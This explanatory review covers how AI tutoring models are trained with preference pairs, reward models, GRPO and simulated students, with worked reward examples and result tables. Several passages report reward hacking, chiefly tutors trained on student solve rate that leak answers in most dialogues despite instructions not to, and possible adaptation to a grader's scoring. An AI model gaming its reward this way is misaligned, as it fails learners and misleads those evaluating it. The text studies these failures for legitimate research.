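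Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pedagogical Principles*, introduced multi-horizon preference optimisation, which rewards a reply both for how well it teaches in that turn and for how the conversation goes afterwards, as estimated from simulated continuations. A hint that leads to a wrong answer can therefore be preferred to an easy question if the student does better three turns later. The method refines the tutor repeatedly in conversation with a simulated student, so the preferences can keep up with changes in the tutor's behaviour, which a fixed set of pairs cannot do. Adak and colleagues observe that objectives like these are closer to what matters for the learner but depend more heavily on the models that estimate them. If the simulated student recovers from a bad explanation more easily than a child would, the estimated value of later turns will be wrong.

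### Pairs that differ in one respect

Replies from two different models tend to differ in many ways besides teaching, including length, vocabulary and tone. A tutor trained on such pairs may learn those differences instead. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, tried to prevent this by making pairs in which one reply is a light edit of the other.

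Four annotators with at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing first compared replies from MRBench, then agreed on an order of priorities. Factual accuracy ranked highest, followed by finding the mistake, scaffolding, addressing the core misconception, not revealing the final answer, and clarity. Their preferences did not always follow the MRBench labels. When a student answered 99 to 6 × 9 + 2, the annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" to an explanation of the order of operations. A weighted sum of the labels had scored the explanation higher, 4.55 to 3.30, largely because the question did not show where the mistake was.

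Petukhova and Kochmar then tested whether models could label preferences directly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 58 to 66 per cent of 337 pairs, too low for labelling at scale. So they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the easier task of making an existing reply better or worse in a stated respect, such as how clearly it shows where the student went wrong. The direction of the edit determines which reply is preferred, so no model has to judge the pair. Two annotators who checked samples agreed with 97 and 92 per cent of the resulting orderings.

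They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* and treats the probability that people prefer *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ as σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. DPO replaces *r* in this expression with *β* times the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it needs no separate reward model.

The best version had 0.5 billion parameters and picked the annotators' preferred reply in 74 per cent of 414 test pairs, where guessing would get half. Two general-purpose reward models with 8 billion parameters each scored 64 and 68 per cent. Trained on the edited pairs alone, the small model scored 69 per cent. It reached 74 per cent when Petukhova and Kochmar combined pairs ranked by the weighted MRBench labels with only one group of edits, either those that improved how a reply located the mistake or those that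 improved how it addressed the misconception.

That last gain is less secure than it looks. Petukhova and Kochmar tried many mixtures, which scored between 67 and 74 per cent on the same test pairs, but two larger models trained on the two best mixtures scored only 68 to 70 per cent. The annotators whose choices made up the test also set the priorities behind the edits, and none is described as a teacher. Petukhova and Kochmar expect that teachers with different philosophies might rank the priorities differently.

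In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar used similar pairs to train the tutor itself. They treated incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, written by language models, as students' work. GPT-5 wrote a good tutoring reply to each one. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of the reply, each spoiling one aspect: factual accuracy, identifying the mistake, addressing the misconception, withholding the answer, or clarity. This produced 29,390 pairs. Many of the supposedly less clear replies were harmless paraphrases, so those pairs counted for half as much in training.

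GPT-5 judged only 14 per cent of replies from the untrained Qwen3-8B to be factually sound. Fine-tuning on examples raised this to 60 per cent when the tutor could also see the correct solution and whether the student was right. DPO then barely improved it. The tutor kept copying wrong numbers from the problem or the student's work, so the researchers made 20,000 more pairs in which the rejected reply contained altered numbers. Repeating DPO with these pairs raised the figure to 70 per cent.

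Preference training could also make replies less accurate. After fine-tuning on examples, 84 per cent of replies from GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, were factually sound, but this fell to 67 per cent after DPO.

Ten annotators, all professors or graduate students in language processing, compared about 35 pairs of replies for each of three questions and could call a pair equal. They preferred the example-trained Qwen3-8B to the untrained one in 68 per cent of cases, but preferred the DPO version to the example-trained one in only 35 per cent. They preferred the DPO version to GPT-5 in 54 per cent, a narrow margin on so few comparisons. When GPT-5 lost, annotators usually complained that it revealed the final answer or gave the student less help in reasoning. This is slightly odd because GPT-5 had written the good replies the tutor learned from. One possible explanation is that a fifth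 of the spoiled replies gave away the answer, so the tutor was trained on many examples of a fault to avoid, one that GPT-5 still has.

### Replies and preferences from people

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar considered human-written pairs too expensive. An expert tutor would have to read each solution, find the mistake, and write good feedback along with several controlled, worse versions of it. Paid human work can also be unusable. According to *TeachLM* (2025), Google hired contractors to impersonate students in its early work on LearnLM, but their conversations were too noisy for training, and the company used synthetic dialogues made with guidance from education experts.

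In the later version of *LearnLM*, people supply preferences instead. Each training conversation begins with an instruction about teaching, such as a ban on revealing the answer or a request for a motivating tone. Raters judge how closely the model's replies follow that instruction. Their judgements are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the tutor through reinforcement learning.

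The example dialogues need equally specific instructions, because a model learns to ignore vague instructions that do not help it predict the reply. The LearnLM Team found that fine-tuning on such examples helped somewhat and that reinforcement learning from the raters' preferences helped much more. Educators and other teaching experts joined at the evaluation stage and, on average, preferred LearnLM with a strength of 13 per cent over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built on, and 31 per cent over GPT-4o.

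Developers have to keep collecting human judgements, because a separately fine-tuned tutor soon falls behind newer general models. The LearnLM Team therefore mixes its tutoring data into Gemini's ordinary training. This also protects against the kind of loss seen in the Vicuna experiments, because the model continues to train on reasoning, factual accuracy and safety while it learns to tutor.

*TACT* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started from what real teachers wrote in 260 one-to-one English lessons, held by text chat between two teachers and thirteen learners. Because the lessons already existed, much of the work was labelling what each learner had just done and what the teacher was trying to do in response. Models helped with the labelling and people audited it. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, then learned from 2,702 examples to reproduce the teacher's next turn.

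Teachers' turns include many brief acknowledgements and changes of subject, and a model can copy these without learning when a teacher would correct a mistake or let it pass. Yang and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model grades each new reply using the teacher's actual reply and its labels as a guide. The teachers' judgement still shapes the tutor at this stage, but only as the grading model interprets it.

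On a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built around the same criteria, a model judge scored the tutor 0.63 before training and 0.83 afterwards, and the share of replies that gave away too much fell from 35 to 3 per cent. The difference was smaller when fifty learners chatted with four unnamed tutors and rated them out of 7. The trained tutor averaged 5.54 and the untrained one 5.15, while two leading models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, averaged 5.47 and 5.45. The improvement was smallest for helping learners correct themselves.

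Two teachers are a narrow sample, and a tutor trained on their lessons will pick up their habits, just as one trained on GPT-4o's replies picks up GPT-4o's. But the transcripts also record what real learners wrote after each reply, which a stronger model can only predict. Yang and colleagues trained on the teachers' turns but did not measure whether learners went on to correct their own mistakes, which they left to later work.

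## Reinforcement learning against a grader's score

Reinforcement learning lets the tutor model learn from what happens after it gives a hint, which it cannot do from a fixed set of examples or preference pairs. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built a compact system for this, and later projects have reused much of its design.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use three models. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays the student and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is the grader. Only the tutor changes during training. The problems come from BigMath, a large mathematics collection, and each has a single numerical answer. The researchers kept those that the student model solved between 1 and 60 per cent of the time without help. The tutor receives the problem but not the answer, and it solves only 66 per cent of these problems on its own.

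A dialogue starts with either the student's attempt or a message from the tutor, chosen at random, and lasts up to 16 turns. The student then tries the problem eight more times with the whole conversation in its context. The share of these eight answers that are correct is the solve rate, *r*_sol.

The grader reads the dialogue under two sets of instructions. The first asks whether the tutor revealed the answer or worked through key steps without involving the student. The second concerns style, and rejects overlong messages, tutors who talk more than the student, and exchanges that sound unnatural. The grader applies each set twice, which produces four verdicts. The teaching score, *r*_ped, is 1 if all four are "accept" and 0 if even one is "reject". The reward for the dialogue is

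*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1)*λ*

where *λ* is a penalty that the developer chooses. An accepted dialogue earns its solve rate. A rejected one earns its solve rate minus *λ*. Separate rewards and penalties cover formatting, overlong turns and ending the conversation promptly.

### How the reward changes the tutor

The training method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tutor model holds eight separate dialogues about the same problem. They differ because both models choose their words partly at random. The program then compares each dialogue's reward with the rest of the group:

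*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

*A*ᵢ is the advantage of dialogue *i*. If it is positive, training makes the tutor's words in that dialogue more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. The update resembles supervised fine-tuning on the tutor's own dialogues, with each dialogue's loss computed only on the tutor's turns and multiplied by the dialogue's advantage. Some older methods train a second model to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

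In this example, the problem is 2(x + 3) = 14 and the simulated student has written 2x + 3 = 14. The four dialogues below are invented, and the group is half the usual size to keep the arithmetic short.

- **Full solution:** the tutor writes out every line, ending with x = 4.
- **Heavy hint:** the tutor writes "So 2x = 8. What is 8 divided by 2?"
- **Guided:** the tutor asks what the 2 multiplies, then has the student test the answer 5.5 in the original equation.
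- **Vague:** the tutor keeps asking whether the student is sure.

| Dialogue | Correct answers afterwards | Grader | Reward, *λ* = 0 | Advantage | Reward, *λ* = 0.75 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 8 of 8 | Rejected | 1.000 | +1.07 | 0.250 | −0.53 |
| Heavy hint | 7 of 8 | Rejected | 0.875 | +0.53 | 0.125 | −1.07 |
| Guided | 6 of 8 | Accepted | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 | +1.60 |
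| Vague | 3 of 8 | Accepted | 0.375 | −1.60 | 0.375 | 0 |

With no penalty, the full solution scores highest because the student can copy it. The guided dialogue's score equals the group average, so training does not encourage it. With a penalty of 0.75, training makes only the guided dialogue more probable.

The guided dialogue receives a higher reward than the full solution once *λ* exceeds 0.25, the difference between their solve rates. Even at 0.75, the full solution would have received a higher reward than the vague dialogue (0.250 versus 0.125) if the vague dialogue had led to only one correct answer. When *λ* is above 1, no rejected dialogue can receive a higher reward than an accepted one.

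The heavy hint scores lower than the full solution at 0.75, although it leaves the student slightly more to do. Both receive the same penalty, but the full solution produces more correct answers, so among rejected dialogues, telling the student more earns a higher reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version that removes this incentive by giving every rejected dialogue a reward of −*λ*, whatever the student does afterwards.

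The result also depends heavily on the grader's verdicts. If the grader had accepted the heavy hint all four times, the hint would have earned 0.875 and beaten the guided dialogue. Requiring four acceptances makes such a mistake less likely, but all four verdicts come from the same model and may be wrong in the same way.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that GRPO itself gives extra weight to problems on which the rewards hardly vary, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven of eight dialogues earn 0.5 and the last earns 0.625, the last has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.0. A difference of 0.125 is one correct answer in eight, which could easily be luck. If all eight dialogues earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the tutor learns nothing from that problem.

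Every word the tutor wrote in a dialogue gets the same advantage, so a clumsy second message in an otherwise successful dialogue becomes more probable along with the good ones. This should partly average out over many dialogues if clumsy messages usually lead to lower rewards.

A training run took about 48 hours on four data-centre graphics processors and cost roughly $400. It covered about a fifth of the 10,000 training problems.

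### Student success against answer leakage

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 problems held back from training. To avoid rewarding tutors for adapting to the training grader, they used a model from another family, Gemma3-27B, to judge whether each tutor leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues with leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 29.3 |
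| Trained, *λ* = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained, *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained, *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Trained, *λ* = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| Trained, *λ* = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| Trained, *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on accepted dialogues | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Preference-trained on dialogue pairs | 16.4 | 35.6 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 |

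Rewarding only the student's success tripled leakage, from 29.3 to 89.5 per cent, even though the tutor was instructed never to reveal the answer. A penalty of 0.75 cut leakage to 10.6 per cent but reduced the rise in solve rate by about 11 points. Leakage was higher at penalties of 1.0 and 1.25 than at 0.75. Only one figure is reported for each penalty, so some of this may be chance variation between training runs.

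The fine-tuned and preference-trained tutors learned from the same kind of simulated dialogues, filtered or ranked by the same graders, but they leaked slightly more than the untrained model. One likely reason is that their data came from a fixed set of conversations, whereas during reinforcement learning the graders kept scoring the current tutor's responses. This comparison is more direct evidence for reinforcement learning than comparisons between projects that used different data and graders.

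LearnLM almost never leaked the answer, but the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may hold back too much when a student needs direct help. That is possible, but the solve rate is a poor test of it. The student answers the same problem with the tutor's messages still in context, so a tutor that states the answer gets credit for whatever the student copies. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward and trained on the grader's verdicts alone, leakage fell to 3.4 per cent and the gain in solve rate fell to 7.6 points, close to LearnLM's results.

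Training a model to tutor could also weaken the mathematical ability it needs for tutoring. The hard version with *λ* = 1 dropped only slightly, from 77.9 to 77.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 86.8 to 86.1 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 75.4 to 73.6 on the harder MATH500. The tutor fine-tuned on accepted dialogues dropped much further in mathematics, to 79.5 on GSM8K and 66.0 on MATH500.

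These tests did not include the *λ* = 0.75 tutor, which has the best balance in the results above. On the separate MathTutorBench benchmark, its problem-solving accuracy fell from 87 to 79 per cent. Its replies scored better for scaffolding than the untrained model's. But it was slightly worse at locating students' mistakes, which is not surprising because the reward has no term for diagnosis.

Neither set of grader instructions covers mathematical accuracy. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present one dialogue as good guidance even though the tutor gets the answer wrong. In the question, someone means to press the squaring key on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number must have been 81, so the intended answer was 81², or 6,561. The *λ* = 0.75 tutor led the student to 81 and said it was the correct answer. The tutor then said "we're not giving the answer away", asked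 for the answer again, and praised the student for repeating it. The solve-rate part of the reward would be lower for this dialogue because 81 is wrong. If 81 had been right, the reward would have depended on whether the grader detected that the student was only repeating the tutor's answer.

### Testing the student on a different problem

A tutor gains less from stating an answer if the student must later solve a different problem. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) built this into the reward in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Macina and Sachan also worked on the earlier system.

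After the dialogue, the student attempts a new problem that needs the same method. For example, a student tutored on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 is then asked for the sum for 34,034. The program replaces every tutor message with the word "(hidden)", so the student can use only what it wrote itself. When the student improves, the reward is the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If it solved the new problem 25 per cent of the time before the dialogue and 40 per cent afterwards, the reward is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

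Macina and colleagues also had a grader apply two yes/no checks. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and the tutor must not hand over the solution. A dialogue that fails either check receives a fixed −0.2. A tutor fails the second check if it names the key method before the student has made any attempt, even if it phrases the method as a question. The heavy hint in the example above, which leaves only arithmetic, would also fail this check.

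The second check is still needed when the tutor's words are hidden, even though stating the answer no longer helps. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with 4 billion parameters without either check, and it handed over the solution in 61 per cent of dialogues, compared with 31 per cent for the tutor trained with both. The students' gains were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Giving the solution neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training had little effect on how often the tutor did it. Each version was trained only once, at one model size, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

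They also retested the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had released. It gave away the solution in 83 per cent of dialogues, compared with 93 per cent for the same model before it was trained as a tutor. In the original tests, the model without that training gave away the solution in only 29.3 per cent of dialogues. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two projects used different graders and dialogue setups, but the improvement looks much smaller in the retest. A leakage rate evidently depends as much on the grader and its instructions as on the tutor.

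The reward is not tied to any particular teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show which techniques raise the reward under this test. In a larger version with 27 billion parameters, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9 to 22 per cent of the tutor's moves. Such requests suit the reward because the student's explanation remains available in the final test. Encouragement stayed rare, at about 2 per cent.

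The tutor also stopped assigning independent work. The benefit of withdrawing support appears over several problems, but each training dialogue covered only one. Dialogues that covered several problems might reward withdrawing support, but each training example would take more compute.

All these results depend on how closely a simulated student resembles a real one. *StudentSim* (2026) therefore rewards its tutor using a simulator trained on real students' behaviour. Expert raters judged this tutor more accurate and better at guiding than one rewarded using a prompted simulator.

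### Eight objectives in one reward

PEARL's reward covers eight dimensions of teaching, from accuracy to emotional support, while Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used two checks and a solve rate. In a simple average of the eight scores, the dimensions that vary most tend to determine which dialogue ranks highest. Chang and colleagues process the scores in several steps to prevent this.

Their tutor starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and first learns from 193,000 examples of tutoring by DeepSeek-V3.2. Reinforcement learning then uses eight dialogues for each problem. All eight have the same simulated student, with the same starting knowledge and habits, so differences in reward are less likely to come from an easier student.

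After the completion gate, which sets the scores of unfinished dialogues to zero, a program rounds each dimension's average to the nearest of five score bins (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). Averages of 0.62 and 0.78 both become 0.7, so small fluctuations in the reward model's scores usually make no difference. They can change the result near a boundary, since 0.59 becomes 0.5 and 0.61 becomes 0.7.

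Next comes a penalty for long dialogues:

penalised score = *ℓ* + (*s* − *ℓ*) × 0.98ⁿ

Here *s* is the rounded score, *ℓ* is the bottom of its bin, and *n* is the number of turns beyond the shortest completed dialogue in the group. A score of 0.7 belongs to the bin that starts at 0.6. With ten extra turns, it becomes 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.82, or about 0.68. The score cannot fall below 0.6 however long the dialogue is, so it stays above that of a short dialogue that scored 0.5.

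The program then calculates a GRPO-style advantage for each dimension separately and averages the eight advantages. Suppose two dialogues differ in only three dimensions:

| Dialogue | Leakage control | Metacognition | Adaptivity | Sum of scores | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.33 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | +0.33 |

The first dialogue wins if the program adds the scores. If it normalises each dimension first, the first dialogue has advantages of +1, −1 and −1, and the second dialogue wins. Separate normalisation prevents the wide spread of leakage control scores from dominating the total, but here it also makes two small improvements outweigh giving the answer away. The effect is less extreme with eight dialogues, but equal changes in score can still count unequally, even when the dimensions have equal weights.

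Chang and colleagues added these components one at a time and scored each version with PEARL's own reward model. A round is one exchange between tutor and student.

| Version | Average score | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| Trained on examples | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| With separate normalisation | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| With score bins | 92.1 | 15.0 |
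| With turn penalty | 92.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but dialogues became two and a half times as long. Metacognition gained the most, rising from 57.9 to 90.8. In a longer dialogue, there are more chances to ask the reflective questions that this dimension rewards. Leakage control fell slightly, from 75.9 to 74.1, and recovered only when Chang and colleagues normalised the dimensions separately.

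The turn penalty then cut the dialogues from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. This is a large effect for a factor of 0.98, and normalisation probably explains much of it. If all eight dialogues fall in the same bin for emotional support, their scores in that dimension differ only because of length. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages, so even a mild penalty can strongly favour shorter dialogues.

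Shorter dialogues raised accuracy from 88.4 to 94.0 and leakage control from 84.7 to 89.3, but lowered Socratic guidance from 93.3 to 88.6 and adaptivity from 93.9 to 90.7. The average score does not show whether this was a good exchange, because that depends on how much a teacher would value the extra questions.

The reward model that scored these versions also supplied the training reward, so some of the increase could reflect adaptation to its scoring. Chang and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro score the untrained and final versions separately. Its scores of 69.1 and 84.2 were both much lower than those from PEARL's reward model, but the improvement of 15.1 points was slightly larger than the 13.3 points under PEARL's model. The gain therefore does not depend on that one model. However, Gemini-3.1-Pro is not a fully independent check, because PEARL's reward model was trained on scores from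 Gemini-3-Pro, an earlier model in the same family. Gemini-3.1-Pro also did not score the intermediate versions, so the evidence for each component's contribution comes only from PEARL's reward model.

### Scoring single replies

Simulating whole dialogues takes a lot of computing power. *Cultivating Helpful, Personalized, and Creative AI Tutors* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes EduAlign, a system that instead scores single replies, without a simulated student or a solve rate.

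Song and colleagues trained a reward model with 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions and answers. It scores each reply from 0 to 2 for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity, and the final reward is a weighted sum of the three scores. Helpfulness here mostly means promoting positive and socially responsible values. A tutor model with 72 billion parameters writes five replies to each prompt, and GRPO compares them in the same way as the dialogues above.

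Song and colleagues trained one version of the reward model on labels from human experts and another on labels from language models. The second matched its reference labels more often, with accuracy of 79 per cent against 62 for helpfulness, 91 against 84 for personalisation and 81 against 70 for creativity. Song and colleagues suggest that human annotators applied the standards less consistently. This may be true, but consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are right, and experts can disagree because a teaching question has more than one good answer.

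After training, the tutor's scaffolding score on MathTutorBench rose from 54.4 to 58.4, and its score for following teaching instructions on the harder problems rose from 90.2 to 97.9. Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed. A reward for single replies can therefore improve how a model responds at one point in a conversation.

### Rewarding the tutor's hidden reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a tutoring program can hide this text from the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues let their tutor plan in this way but rewarded only the correct formatting of the plan. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, reward its content as well:

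*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1) × 0.75 + (*r*_think − 0.6) × 0.3

The first two terms are those of the earlier system with *λ* = 0.75. For the third, GPT-4o-mini scores the hidden reasoning from 0 to 1. This score, *r*_think, depends on whether the reasoning attends to the student's level and misconceptions, includes a teaching strategy, links concepts, and focuses more on the student's understanding than on solving the problem. Raising *r*_think from 0 to 1 adds 0.3 to the reward, slightly more than two extra correct answers out of eight would add. Subtracting 0.6 has no effect under GRPO because it lowers every reward in the group, and therefore the average, by the same amount.

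Lee and colleagues tried this reward with two sets of tutor instructions. With general instructions, the reward made almost no difference. The gain in solve rate went from 28.1 to 28.4 points, and leakage went from 18.0 to 18.2 per cent. The other set followed four steps from the mathematician George Pólya: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and look back. With these instructions, the reward raised the gain in solve rate from 27.5 to 29.4 points and reduced leakage from 21.4 to 17.2 per cent.

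These are small differences for one training run per condition and 500 test problems. GPT-4o-mini also judged leakage in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to that grader. The paper reports a much larger benefit from hidden reasoning itself, with solve rate rising by 28.1 points instead of 12.0. However, that comparison uses two different base models, and the one that reasons may have been better at mathematics or tutoring before training.

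A grader can also give a high score to reasoning that has little influence on the tutor's reply. The experiment measures both the reasoning and the reply, but does not test whether changing the reasoning changes the reply. A more direct test would replace a good plan in the reasoning with a poor one and compare the replies.

Lee and colleagues also tested larger models that they had instructed but not trained as tutors. With the Pólya instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the student's solve rate by 39 points and leaked in 11 per cent of cases, beating their best trained tutor on both measures. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter tutor, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the training method. A developer who can afford to run the larger model may still get better results by giving it good instructions than by training a small one.

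## The simulated student

Each update in reinforcement learning compares several dialogues about the same problem, and the comparison is fair only if the learner starts each one in the same state. A child who has worked through a problem once cannot return to that state for seven more dialogues, but a language model playing the child can, at two or three cents a dialogue based on the costs Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report. Records of real learners are too sparse to replace the simulated student. For example, the median learner in the collection of English learners' essays used in *StudentSim* wrote three essays.

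### Roles, profiles and states of knowledge

The simplest simulated student is an ordinary chat model prompted to play one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to act as a student, avoid long messages and let the teacher guide it. They also told it that it might or might not already know how to solve the problem, and that it should "collaborate with the teacher" because it would be tested afterwards. They did not specify what the student knew, so its knowledge depended on the model's own abilities.

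A simulated student often knows too much. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, found that strong models without further guidance beat the average student in every grade. Telling the models to answer at a particular grade level changed their scores, but no combination of model and instructions matched the average student across subjects and grades. Adak and colleagues call this hazard competence leakage, in which the student solves the problem with knowledge it is not supposed to have and the tutor is credited with the result.

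A profile gives the model more detail about the student it plays. For the MathDial dialogues, GPT-3.5 wrote an incorrect solution and then played a student who believed it, with a name, a gender and a type of confusion. Other projects specify personality traits. The danger with profiles is leakage, in which the description directly determines the replies. For example, a student described as confused about brackets might say that it always forgets to multiply the second term, which would make any tutor look good at diagnosis.

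*StudentSim* trains its simulators on real people's records. For each subject, it trains one shared model on many students, then trains each copy of that model further on one student. In chess, the shared model learned from 100 players, and each of the 30 copies had about 1,000 further records. In English writing, each copy had only about 73 further records.

PEARL's simulator keeps an explicit record of what the student knows. Chang and colleagues build and run it in these steps, illustrated here with the pupil solving 2(x + 3) = 14:

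1. A language model reads the problem and its solution and lists the knowledge required. For this equation, the list might include multiplication, expanding a bracket, and doing the same thing to both sides.
2. Fixed rules, based on school curricula, connect these items in a prerequisite graph. An arrow from multiplication to expanding a bracket means that a student must master multiplication before expanding brackets.
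3. The simulator assigns the student a level of mastery for each item. This pupil is weak on expanding brackets and sound on the rest.
4. The student also gets a profile with five parts: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, ability to express ideas, and attention.
5. Before each reply, a planning step chooses what the student intends to do, such as attempt the next line, ask for help or wander off the subject.
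6. The simulator writes a reply that fits the intention, the mastery levels and the profile, then revises it if it does not match the intention. The pupil might write "2x + 3 = 14?"
7. After the tutor responds, the simulator updates the mastery levels. A good question about what the 2 multiplies might raise the level for brackets.

Chang and colleagues keep the student's knowledge separate from its habits, so they can create, for example, a capable pupil who does not pay attention. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same model they turned into the tutor, writes the student's replies without any training as a student. It can easily solve the equation, and the mastery record is only an instruction to write as if it could not.

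The simulator's added complexity had a modest effect on the first stage of training. A tutor trained on example dialogues with this simulator scored 81.5, compared with 79.4 for one trained on dialogues with a simpler prompted student. Both scores come from PEARL's own reward model.

### Why a higher solve rate is not learning

Tutoring does not change a simulated student the way learning changes a person, who can still use what they learned the next day without notes. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store its knowledge, stay fixed during a dialogue. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues retest it on the same problem with the conversation still in its input. Without the conversation, the solve rate would fall back to its starting level, which averaged about 25 per cent on their problems.

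Even when the tutor reveals none of the solution, some of the gain in solve rate may have little to do with teaching. Before the dialogue, the student has only the problem. Afterwards, it also has its earlier working and has had several turns to notice a mistake. A tutor that wrote only "check that again" might also raise the solve rate, so it would be a useful control.

The stricter test in *The Assistance Dilemma* gives the student a new problem immediately after the conversation and hides the tutor's messages, but the student can still read its own. The test therefore measures whether the dialogue left the student with useful notes, which is closer to learning but does not test memory.

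PEARL's mastery levels rise during a dialogue, which looks more like learning, but the simulator's update rule determines how quickly. If a single hint raises mastery more than it would in a child, the tutor will learn to move on too soon. Adak and colleagues list such mismatched learning dynamics as a hazard, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator covers short interactions and does not model long-term learning.

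### What PEARL's checks establish

Chang and colleagues took 1,000 moments from real tutoring chats on Eedi, a mathematics learning platform, and had the simulator write the student's next reply from the chat up to that point. Human experts compared the unlabelled real and simulated replies and correctly identified which was which 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They would have scored the same if they had recognised the real reply with certainty in just under a quarter of the pairs and guessed in the rest.

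Simpler simulators came close. The experts were right 63.3 per cent of the time with the MathDial student and 65.3 per cent with the student from SocraticLM, another tutoring project. With about 1,000 judgements for each, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The test was also easier than training, where the simulator has to write the student's side of the whole dialogue, because in the test a real student had written all the earlier messages.

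Chang and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-Pro to judge whole dialogues. It rated their simulator's realism at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for MathDial's and 3.49 for SocraticLM's. It also detected a wider range of behaviour in their simulator, including frustration or disengagement in 2.9 per cent of turns, which it never detected in the other two. Yet PEARL's students made wholly incorrect attempts in only 4.5 per cent of turns, and Gemini identified a misconception in 1.7 per cent. A tutor trained on such students gets little practice with pupils like the one who expanded the bracket wrongly.

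Chang and colleagues also checked whether the tutor had learned tricks that worked on only one simulator. They compared the trained tutor with its base model under all three:

| Simulated student | Base model | Trained tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

The gains are good evidence that the improvement does not depend on the quirks of PEARL's simulator, but much weaker evidence that it would carry over to children. The scores all came from PEARL's reward model, which rates the tutor's conduct and does not measure learning. All three simulated students are language models and may follow hints more readily than children do. The trained tutor scored nearly the same with each of them, which could mean that it adapts well to different students or that the score hardly depends on the student.

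### Comparisons with real pupils

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with real pupils, using Eedi chats between trained tutors and middle-school pupils. Each simulator was given a real conversation up to some point and wrote the next message, which the researchers compared with the pupil's own. They gave GPT-4.1 almost the same student instructions that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used. They also tried giving it a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same conversation, and they trained a small Llama model on real pupils' messages.

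| How often the simulator matched the pupil | GPT-4.1, instructions only | GPT-4.1 with summary | Trained Llama (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of move | 50% | 51% | 68% |
| Both right or both wrong | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| Same error, when the pupil was wrong | 2% | 19% | 5% |

GPT-4.1's 59 per cent for correctness is less impressive than it looks, because it mostly gave correct answers and most of the pupils' answers were correct too. When a pupil did make a mistake, GPT-4.1 almost never made the same one. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring mathematics checked 190 turns and found a similar pattern. Even a perfect simulator would score below 100 per cent, since the same pupil might answer differently on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues do not know the highest achievable score. But a tutor learns to diagnose errors from the ones it meets, so the failure to reproduce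 pupils' mistakes is a serious weakness for training.

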